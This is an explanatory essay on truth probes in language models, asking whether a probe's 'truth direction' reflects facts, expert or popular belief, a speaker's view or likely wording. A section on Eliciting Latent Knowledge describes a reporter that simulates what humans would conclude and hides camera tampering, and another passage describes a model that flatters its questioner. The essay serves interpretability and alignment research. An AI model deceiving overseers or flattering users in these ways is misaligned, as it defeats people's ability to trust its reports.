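# Whether text-trained language models encode the world or human beliefs about it

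## What a truth probe reads and the five things it may be tracking

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. While it processes a sentence, it computes many intermediate numbers that never appear in its output. A truth probe is a very simple classifier that takes only those numbers as input, and researchers have found that it can often sort true sentences from false ones. The model may have learned facts about the world and keep some mark of which sentences fit them, or the probe may be tracking the opinion of specialists, the opinion of the public or the usual wording of a sentence. On ordinary facts, all of these nearly always agree with the truth, so a classifier that tracked any one of them would look like a truth detector.

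### From text to hidden states

The training corpus is the text from which the model learns: typically web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and computer code. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then looks up the token that in fact came next and adjusts the model's parameters so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. Over the whole corpus, the procedure makes the following sum as small as it can, where x_t is the token at position t:

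loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

This formula does not depend on whether a text is true. A novel, a geology textbook and a hoax all contribute terms of the same form, and the model lowers its loss on the hoax by predicting its words.

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state or activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a downloadable model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 hidden states. One can picture each of them as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space as a fixed way of weighting the 4,096 numbers and adding them up.

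Token position matters as well as layer. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Hanoi" in "The city of Hanoi is in Poland." cannot depend on "Poland", which comes later. Poulis and colleagues, like several groups before them, therefore use the hidden state at the final token, here the full stop, which can draw on every word in the sentence.

### Fitting a linear probe

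Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a general tool for studying what the layers of a neural network contribute. To fit one for truth, a researcher needs statements with labels, say several hundred sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", about half of them true. She runs each sentence through the model, whose own parameters stay fixed, and saves the hidden state h from one chosen layer. She subtracts the average hidden state of the set, so that the cloud of points sits around zero. Then she searches for a list of weights w, as long as the hidden state itself, for which

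p(true) = σ(w · h), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out close to 1 for the statements with the label "true" and close to 0 for the rest. The product w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. The list w is the truth direction. A sum of zero corresponds to a probability of one half and serves as the threshold: the probe calls anything above it true and anything below it false.

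Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also use a method that needs no search. They average the hidden states of the true and false statements separately, then take the vector from the false average to the true one.

A probe with 4,096 adjustable weights can fit a few hundred labels by chance, so it should be judged on statements left out of the fitting. Marks and Tegmark fit on a random 80 per cent of a dataset and test on the remaining 20, or test on a different dataset, for instance fitting on the locations of cities and testing on the meanings of Spanish words. Poulis and colleagues report the result as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, while a value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but scores the false statements higher.

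*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, points out that researchers train the probe and the model separately. A high score therefore shows that the hidden state carries information that correlates with the label, but not that the model uses it. The score may also reflect what the probe itself has learned. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who refit the probe on randomly assigned labels, where only memorising can help. Linear probes tend to do much better on real labels than on random ones, which is part of their appeal, while more elaborate classifiers often do well on both. But the check suits properties of single words, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, such as truth. *Not One Belief* (2026), a recent study of how models' answers hold up in conversation, still gives the same warning about truth probes.

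A probe can turn information in the hidden state into correct labels even if the model never uses the information that way. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares this to forecasting share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reporting the opposite. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them, and he follows his own bad predictions when he buys shares.

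### The candidates and the cases that separate them

A truth probe learns to predict the labels on its training statements, so it may track any property that coincides with those labels. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that was trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, and then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. They list eleven properties that a probe could track instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X".

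The truth direction may track any of five main candidates. The first is the world, meaning whether things are as the statement describes them, whatever anyone has written. The second is expert consensus, which is what most specialists writing in the corpus assert. The third is popular belief, which is what most people hold or repeat, whether or not specialists agree. The fourth is the speaker's view, which is what the particular writer or character in the text would assert. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges both common belief and the view of a person mentioned in the text as possible confounds, but argues that its results are valuable regardless of whose beliefs they reflect. The fifth is text likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the string of words. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that truth in natural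 text is mixed with style, topic and frequency, which is a reason to take this last candidate seriously.

Ordinary test statements can't be used to distinguish between most of these. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own statements, which are simple and uncontroversial by design, can't separate truth from common belief. Faulty labels make the problem worse. Levinstein and Herrmann found "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch" in a widely used dataset of scientific facts, although it is not clearly true. If a dataset marks many such sentences as true, a probe that tracks popular belief will score higher than one that tracks the truth.

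A test set can show which of two candidates a probe tracks only if it includes separating cases, which are statements whose labels differ between the two candidates. If the labels match on every statement, any probe will be equally accurate as a detector of either candidate, and adding more statements of the same kind won't help. Separating cases also need to be scored on their own, because a few of them barely affect the average over a large set. For example, if 20 of 1,000 statements are popular misconceptions, a perfect detector of popular belief still scores 98 per cent against the true labels.

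| Statement | World | Expert consensus | Popular belief | Speaker's view | Text likelihood | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Hanoi is in Poland." | false | false | false | no speaker given | low | nothing |
| "The city of Paris is not in France." | false | false | false | no speaker given | high | likely wording from world, experts and public |
| "Napoleon was unusually short." | false | false | true | no speaker given | probably high | public from experts and world |
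| "The Earth is flat", in a flat-earther's post | false | false | false | true | high within the post | speaker from world, experts and public |
| "The continents do not move", for a model that learned only from text published before 1930 | false | true | true | true | high | world from everything else |

The model that Marks and Tegmark tested rated "France" the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false. A probe that marks the sentence false is therefore not simply tracking likely wording. Negation can also show that a probe is tracking something else instead of truth. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on plain sentences about cities and got nearly perfect scores from the fourth layer onwards. On the negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. They had presumably learned something like whether the city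 and country belong together, which matches truth in the plain sentences but not in the negated ones, so tests on plain sentences alone could not have revealed the problem.

Napoleon was about 1.68 metres tall by most estimates, close to the average for a Frenchman of his time. Historians have said so for decades, but much of the public still believes he was short. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar misconception, that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and notes that models assert such errors as fluently as facts. If a probe marks the claim that Napoleon was short as false, we can rule out that it is tracking popular belief, but it could be tracking either his actual height or what historians write about it. A verdict of "true" is harder to interpret. The probe's direction might track popular belief or how often the phrase appears, or the model might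 have learned too little of what historians write for any probe to find.

After three paragraphs about the ice wall in the flat-earther's post, a good predictor expects more flat-earth claims, so text likelihood matches the speaker's view rather than the truth. Rephrasing can separate likelihood from the speaker's view, because a flat-earth claim in clumsy, unusual words is still what the writer thinks but is improbable as text. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) built many cases in which the speaker's view differs from the truth. For each of 15 historical characters and types, they generated 120 statements that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as the claim, for Darwin, that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with 120 statements on matching topics that are also false today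 but that the character would have rejected. Since both groups are false today, truth cannot explain why a probe would score them differently once the model plays Darwin. The speaker's view could explain it, and so could likelihood, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

The statement about continents is the only one in the table on which the truth and expert opinion differ. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most geologists rejected it until the 1960s. Whether the statement separates truth from expert opinion also depends on the training corpus. It doesn't for a model trained on today's text, because most specialists in that corpus write that the continents move, and a geology book from 1925 only adds an unusual opinion. The statement separates the two only for a historical language model, which is trained on nothing published after a chosen year.

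Cases like this are scarce because, to label a statement as one the experts get wrong, a researcher has to know something that the specialists in the corpus did not. Levinstein and Herrmann advise caution with scientific statements that lack full consensus or that later work might overturn, since nobody can label them with confidence. The advice is sound, but following it removes from the dataset the statements researchers need to test whether a probe tracks truth or expert consensus.

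Training a probe without labels does not help much either. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, takes pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" and looks for a direction along which their two probabilities add up to one and lie well away from one half. Levinstein and Herrmann object that other properties pass this test as easily as truth does. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to one. On a settled question, adding "not" to a statement reverses whether the public, specialists and a flat-earther would each agree with it. Text likelihood seems to be the only one of the five candidates that the test could rule out, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are both likely strings of words.

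### Microscope AI

Whether a model tracks the world or only expert opinion matters a good deal for a proposal called microscope AI, which Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Instead of building an agent that acts in the world, developers would train a predictive model on a mass of data, use interpretability tools to work out what it had learned, and act on those findings themselves. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, gave the example of Google Translate, as Hubinger reports it. People now use it for its translations, whereas a microscope would let them study the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. Even so, Olah thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Studying a model trained on text would also yield new science only if the model had learned more than the opinions of the people who wrote the text.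 Suppose that geologists in 1925 had owned a model trained on their own literature and a probe for its truth direction. If the direction followed expert consensus, the probe would have marked Wegener's theory of continental drift false, and the geologists would have learned only that they disagreed with him.

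## Arguments for expecting truth or belief from text prediction

Even without probing a language model, there are reasons to expect it to encode human beliefs and reasons to expect it to encode the world. The training objective depends only on what people write, which suggests that a good predictor models people, including their mistakes. A model trained on the geological literature of 1925, for example, would be trained to predict the errors in that literature as well as the facts. But most people write about the same world, and modeling that world may be the simplest way to predict what they all write.

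### The case for belief

Every text in the corpus has a writer. Let P(writer) be the share of the corpus that a given writer produced. The probability of drawing a particular text from the corpus is then a mixture over all writers:

P(text) = Σ P(writer) × P(text | writer)

A perfect predictor would reproduce this distribution, which does not include the state of the world as a variable. Napoleon's height can affect P(text | writer) only by affecting what the writer asserts, for example because she has read a doctor's measurement of him. If two worlds differed in some fact but people wrote the same words in both, the same training procedure would produce the same model in both, and no probe could find a difference.

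When most writers are wrong, a model that outputs the truth has a higher training loss than one that repeats their error. Shalizi (2025) points out in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that the training loss is a proper scoring function, so a model gets its best average score by matching the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose that 70 per cent of sentences about Napoleon's height call him short and the rest call him average. A model that gives "short" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on that word. A model that gives it only 0.01, because he wasn't short, has an average loss of 3.23.

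The text so far also changes which writers are relevant to predicting what comes next. Suppose flat-earthers produce 1 per cent of all writing about the shape of the Earth, and a paragraph about the ice wall is 1,000 times as likely to come from them as from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flat-earther is writing rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent after that paragraph. A good predictor needs something like this calculation, which doesn't depend on the actual shape of the Earth. The writer's view is therefore directly useful for prediction. Popular belief is also directly useful when the text gives few clues about its writer, as is expert consensus when the text reads like a journal article.

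*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares language models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what many traders know into one number and loses most of the detail, and a language model condenses a body of text in much the same way. On this account, models should be most accurate on matters that the corpus covers often and least accurate on rare or new ones. But Farrell and colleagues also attribute models' fabrications to their having "no conception of truth and falsity", since the models simply sample and generate text.

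That last step is weaker than the rest. How a system produces its output doesn't settle what it computes along the way, and the comparison with markets suggests the opposite conclusion. A buyer who has never seen the fields can infer a failed harvest from a jump in the price of wheat, even though no trader meant to tell him. Farrell and colleagues themselves expect large models to help find patterns "invisible to any particular human". They mainly argue against the idea that models are agents, which a later restatement, *AI as Social Technology*, calls a category error. One can agree with them about that and still expect hidden states to carry information about the world.

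### The case for truth

The mixture formula determines what a perfect predictor outputs but not how it computes that output. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann use this distinction to answer Emily Bender and co-authors' description of language models as "stochastic parrots" and Murray Shanahan's argument that a system which only models likely words cannot be sensitive to their truth. They argue that an investor may care only about profit but still have beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Similarly, tracking the truth could help a model predict words.

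Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that tracking truth always helps. They cite formal work in philosophy and evolutionary theory on situations where accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and others where an organism does better without any beliefs. They therefore consider it largely an empirical question whether language models track truth. They suggest looking for a model's latent variables, which are quantities it never observes but uses to predict what it does observe. For example, someone predicting coin tosses might estimate the coin's bias, although she only sees heads and tails.

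The world is an obvious candidate for such a variable because it is a common cause of so many texts. A railway timetable, a pilot's memoir and a shipping contract may have nothing in common except that the location of Hanoi affects all three. Suppose a corpus mentions the distances between 1,000 cities. There are 499,500 pairs, so storing each distance separately takes 499,500 numbers. Storing a latitude and longitude for each city takes only 2,000, and the distances follow by geometry. Data compression offers a way to state the general point:

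total description length = bits for the model + bits for the corpus, given the model

A map of the cities increases the first term slightly and reduces the second a lot. It also yields distances that no one has written down, which is the kind of result microscope AI would need.

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimise this total, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that deep networks favour simple fits to their data, and that larger networks do so more strongly. It also argues that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer internal representations can serve them all. Truth might also help with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, an idea called the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

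None of this guarantees that the most compact model is true. If every writer misplaces Hanoi in a different way, the shortest description stores the correct location once and treats the errors as noise, but if they all rely on the same faulty atlas, it stores the wrong location given in the atlas. A coherent false theory can also compress the writings of people who believe it. Researchers have since tested this possibility by altering the training text.

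Still, the common-cause argument limits what we can conclude from the example of two worlds with identical texts. Worlds that differ in an important fact usually leave different traces. If the continents had never moved, geologists would probably not have reported such similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Those reports were in print by 1925, so a corpus can contain evidence against the views of the experts who wrote it. It is much less clear whether training would lead a model to combine that evidence. A model can predict the next field report, and the author's remark that continents don't move, without reconciling the two.

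### Averaging over many writers

One might hope that a large corpus corrects for individual mistakes. Suppose 101 writers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k writers out of 101. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, far more often than any single writer. With p = 0.4, it is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Pooling removes errors that point in different directions, but it strengthens errors that most writers share. An accuracy below one half usually means that something misleads people in the same direction, as British caricatures did with Napoleon's height.

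Copying can do nearly as much damage even when the typical writer is reliable. If all 101 writers repeat one source that is right with probability 0.6, their majority is also right with probability 0.6, and the other 100 texts add nothing. Partial copying is almost as bad. If 30 writers repeat the source and the other 71 judge independently, each with accuracy 0.6, the majority is almost certain to be right when the source is right. When the source is wrong, 51 of the 71 independent writers must be right to outvote it, and the chance of that is only about 3 per cent. Overall, the majority is right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if all 101 writers were independent. Much of a web corpus consists of people repeating encyclopaedias, news agencies and one another, so the number of texts that make a claim is a poor measure of the independent evidence for it. Agreement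 among specialists who learned from the same textbooks is weak evidence for the same reason.

A language model that fits its corpus learns how often writers give each answer. If 60 per cent of writers give the right answer, the loss favours a probability of 0.6 for that answer, not 0.98. This becomes a majority vote only when a user picks the most probable answer, or possibly when a hidden state summarises what writers in general assert. A probe that reads such a summary would score well on questions where people make scattered mistakes, but would give wrong answers with high confidence where people make the same mistake.

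### Why human labels cannot settle the matter

Even if a model stores both the truth and what people believe, a researcher would still have to get the probe to read the right one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a general version of this problem. In its example, a vault protects a diamond with elaborate machinery. A predictor takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. To predict that misleading footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow.

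The developers then train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations in which people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports where it is.
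- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and reports that.

In the simple situations, a careful person reaches the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Correct labels therefore don't favour the translator, and labelling mistakes favour the simulator, just as they favour a probe that tracks popular belief. The reporters differ only when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, which is when the diamond's owner needs an honest answer.

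A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and people supply its labels too. The problem may be worse for text than for the vault. The vault's predictor must represent the tampering because the footage depends on it, but a text predictor might do very well without determining whether the experts are right, which would leave a direct translator with nothing to translate. Much of a language model's ordinary task is predicting what people will conclude, so its hidden states probably already contain the information that a human simulator needs. Restricting the probe to a single direction doesn't obviously help, since expert consensus could also lie along one.

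Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the risk with the example of a language model that gives whatever answer its questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks for a superintelligent insight, the model answers that his outgroup is to blame for all problems, which delights him.

Changing the training method can help only if the change favours the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses this internal state to pick at random one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary as much as the reward requires but don't reveal what happened to the diamond.

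### Form, meaning and convergence

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, object more basically that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. They define form as the observable marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and then starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it can't follow instructions for building a coconut catapult. When the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful advice.

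The bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction of what text models could do, since current models give workable advice on far harder problems. The argument about definitions is stronger. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts that this argument succeeds if meaning requires a link to something non-linguistic, but points out that the conclusion rules out very little. By that definition, a translation system would work without meaning even if it had a rich internal model of the world and consulted it to interpret every sentence, as long as it had built the model from language alone. A truth probe could still read such a model. Bender and Koller also warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, because speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. That warning applies to truth probes whether or not one accepts the octopus argument.

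*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) replies that text carries information about meaning because writers have goals. A person who avoids wasting words will seldom write "I own an animal" after "I own a dog", and from many such patterns one could learn which sentences entail which. The paper proves that this can be learned from an ideal model's probabilities if speakers are all truthful, or if they try to be informative in the way the philosopher Paul Grice described, though it expresses doubt that real models estimate rare text well enough. The result has limited bearing on truth, because knowing that one sentence entails another does not show whether either is true, and assuming that all speakers are truthful rules out any difference between what they believe and what is true.

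Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn the doubt about meaning into a measurable limit. With M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, they write

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who shares the speaker's situation, and the second is the part that knowing the situation would remove. From this they derive a ceiling on how often any decoder can recover the meaning from any representation of the words, even one built by a perfect learner from unlimited text. For instance, Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, and if a sentence could equally well be about any of four people, no decoder can pick the right one from the sentence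 alone more than a quarter of the time. The ceiling limits how well a probe can read the speaker's view from an ambiguous or ironic remark. It hardly affects "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", whose meaning is clear, and it doesn't limit how much geography a model can learn.

Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, take a position between the two cases. They propose that people build internal models of the world through their own senses and actions, that society encodes those models in language, and that a language model reconstructs their common structure from text. They call the language model's seemingly objective knowledge "pseudo-objective" because it comes from combining many subjective views. If this is right, hidden states should match the world only as far as shared human concepts do.

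The proposal fits the mixture of writers well, but Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for it is limited. Their claim that a good predictor's internal structure must mirror that of its writers is too strong, since differently organised systems can make identical predictions. They also treat each sentence as a sample from society's joint inference about everything its members have experienced. Societies don't pool evidence that well, as the early dismissal of Wegener's case for continental drift shows, and real corpora also contain a lot of fiction, lies and copying.

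Huh and colleagues are the most optimistic that text-trained models encode the world. They hold that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's allegory of the cave. To test this, they took captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they listed the images a vision model placed closest to the image and the captions a language model placed closest to the caption, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models had more overlap, but the score reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

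Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument doesn't cover the cases that matter here. It assumes that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one observation in each medium, and that the event can always be worked out from the observation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this makes the statistics of which things occur together identical in every medium by assumption. A corpus in which some people call Napoleon short and others call him average breaks the assumption, because it contains two descriptions of one fact. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails when observations lose information or contain noise, and suggest that agreement can then rise only as far as the shared information allows. Consistent with this, their models matched better when captions were more detailed. They also expect the biases of larger models to reflect the biases of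 the data more accurately, which is what we would expect if models encode human beliefs.

Critics have also questioned what the models are supposed to be converging on, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, that models converge on the structure that generates their observations, and warns that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. For a text model, that structure includes the people who wrote its training text. Taniguchi and colleagues would expect text and image models to agree anyway, since people write about what they see.

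Colour, the one case that Huh and colleagues examine in detail, is ambiguous in this way. Models trained on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and colour statistics from photographs give roughly the same arrangement. But violet looks more like red to people than green does, although green light is closer to red in wavelength. The arrangement therefore describes human vision better than light. Photographs are not an independent check, because cameras record colour in three channels designed to suit the human eye.

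## Probes on simple true and false statements

Researchers can't tell from theory alone whether predicting text leads a model to keep track of which statements are true, so they have looked for signs of it in hidden states. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark did this with simple true and false statements, using the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. Those models are now several generations old, but later studies have followed the same approach and tested newer models on the same statements.

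### Finding the direction

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that the models were very likely to get right, so that a probe would not fail just because the model didn't know the facts. They wrote one true and one false sentence about the country of each city with more than 500,000 inhabitants. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences. Otherwise, most sentences ending in "China" might have been true, and a probe could have scored well by reading the last word. Another 354 sentences give the meaning of a Spanish word, and 1,980 state that one number between fifty-one and ninety-nine is larger than another. They also wrote opposites by inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

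Marks and Tegmark then worked out which hidden states affect the model's judgement. They showed the model two labelled examples, followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and measured how strongly it favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE" as the next word. They ran the same prompt with Toronto instead of Chicago, saved the hidden states, and copied them one at a time into the Chicago run. Copying a state can raise the probability of "TRUE" only if the model uses that state later. Some of the states that mattered were at the city's name, and some were at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The rest were at the last word of the statement and its full stop, where they then fitted their probes.

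In their preferred probe, which they call a mass-mean probe, the difference between two averages serves as the truth direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(true) = σ(θ · h)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average hidden states of the true and the false statements. Logistic regression, the more common way to find the weights, can miss this direction. If the hidden states also vary with some unrelated property whose direction overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel that variation. This helps it separate true statements from false ones, but moves the weights away from the direction along which the two actually differ. The difference in averages doesn't tilt if the unrelated property is equally common among true and false statements.

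In the two larger models, probes fitted only to number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller", labelled more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. The two sets share hardly any vocabulary, so the probes must have relied on something more abstract than particular words. In the smallest model, by contrast, the number statements clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated cleanly, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". Only the 70-billion-parameter model separated both kinds in the same direction.

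### Likely wording and likely answers

On plain statements, text likelihood nearly coincides with truth. Marks and Tegmark took the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to each sentence and correlated it with the truth label:

| Statements | Correlation between truth and likelihood |
|---|---|
| Locations of cities | .85 |
| Locations of cities, with "not" | −.63 |
| Meanings of Spanish words | .95 |
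| Meanings of Spanish words, with "not" | −.89 |

A probe that tracks likelihood should therefore do well on the plain statements and badly on their negations. To check this, Marks and Tegmark had a language model write 10,000 passages that made no factual claims, ended each with either the most probable token or the 100th most probable, and fitted probes to tell the two endings apart. These probes labelled the plain Spanish translations accurately, but did worse than chance on sets where the likely statements tend to be false. Probes fitted to both plain and negated statements about cities did much better, and their handling of negation carried over to the Spanish translations. So the hidden states hold information about truth, or something very close to it, beyond how probable the wording is.

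This control rules out likely wording as an explanation, but not how likely the model is to settle on a given answer, whatever words it uses to get there. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) consider this second probability in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. "Paris is not in France" is probable as a string of words, yet a model asked whether it is true or false will answer "false". Marks and Tegmark selected statements that their models would almost certainly judge correctly, so the truth and the model's preferred answer are the same on those statements.

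Yu and colleagues separated the two with multiple-choice questions and four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. They fitted one set of probes on questions where the model strongly preferred the correct answer and another on questions where it preferred a wrong one, labelling the correct answer as correct in both. On new questions, they compared each probe with a rule that picks the answer whose words have the highest average log probability. The first set did better than this rule in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the second did worse in all twelve. They also fitted probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelling the one that the model preferred. On a set of school science questions, such a probe still picked the correct answer 78 per cent of the time in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 50 per cent for the log-probability rule.

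This is good evidence that such probes detect what the model treats as true, and that they are wrong when the model is wrong. It is weaker evidence that what the model treats as true is unrelated to what is true. A model that had worked out a fact incorrectly would prefer the wrong answer and represent it internally as true, so a probe trained on labels that contradict that representation would learn to read it backwards. The result also doesn't show why a model prefers an answer, because Yu and colleagues' probes would behave the same way whether the answer was preferred for fitting a compact picture of the world or for being the one most specialists give.

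### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether changing the hidden states along the truth direction changes the output. They gave the model two labelled claims about Spanish words and then a third to judge. While the model processed the third claim, they added θ to the hidden states at its end, scaled so that the probe would take the average false statement for the average true one. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the model's preference for the label "TRUE". They measured the effect on false statements as

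effect = (D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

Suppose that D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and that adding θ raises D for the false ones to 0.45. The effect is then 0.85, because D has moved 85 per cent of the way to its value for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a mass-mean direction computed from plain and negated city statements also had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97. Directions from logistic regression on the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the logistic regression probes classified statements about Spanish words about as accurately as the mass-mean probes.

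The direction comes from statements about cities and also works on statements about Spanish words, so the model uses something general when it judges a statement. But the experiment is weaker evidence about likelihood than the classification tests are, because the mass-mean direction from the passages with likely and unlikely endings also had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, even though it is a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and likelihood correlate at .95 on the plain Spanish statements, and they list the result among their open questions. Running the same intervention on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −.89, would be a harder test.

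Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that none of these experiments distinguishes truth from what most people, or most educated people, believe. A direction representing "most people would accept this" would carry over from numbers to Spanish words just as well, and adding it to the model's activations on a false statement should also make the model label the statement "TRUE". Most of the later studies use the same or similar statements, so their replications have the same ambiguity.

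### Negation

Earlier in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann had found that truth probes could fail on statements containing the word "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network that reads hidden states from a model's late layers, and applied it to a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. Its accuracy on unseen statements of scientific facts was 81 to 83 per cent, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such statements, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. After they added the plain scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had learned some property that correlates with truth in plain sentences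 but not in other kinds.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation that keeps a general truth direction. They model the hidden state of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction that points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The vector t_P depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is plain or negated: it points from false to true in plain sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

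The failures on negation follow from this formula. In plain sentences, the average true statement differs from the average false one by 2(t_G + t_P), so a mass-mean probe that sees only plain sentences learns a mixture of the two vectors. In negated sentences the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). Multiplying the two differences together gives

4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If t_G is longer than t_P, this is positive and the probe works on negations. If they are equally long, the probe does no better than guessing on negations, and if t_P is longer, it gets them backwards. The formula also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. The directions separating true from false for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, at right angles in middle layers, and the same in later layers. Poulis and colleagues' probes showed the same early reversal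 in a newer model.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by fitting the formula to plain and negated statements together, using layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on topics left out of the fitting, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma and Mistral families, and they take this as support for Huh and colleagues' proposal that models converge on a shared representation. However, all of these models learned from similar web text, which would explain the similarity just as well as the models having learned about the same world.

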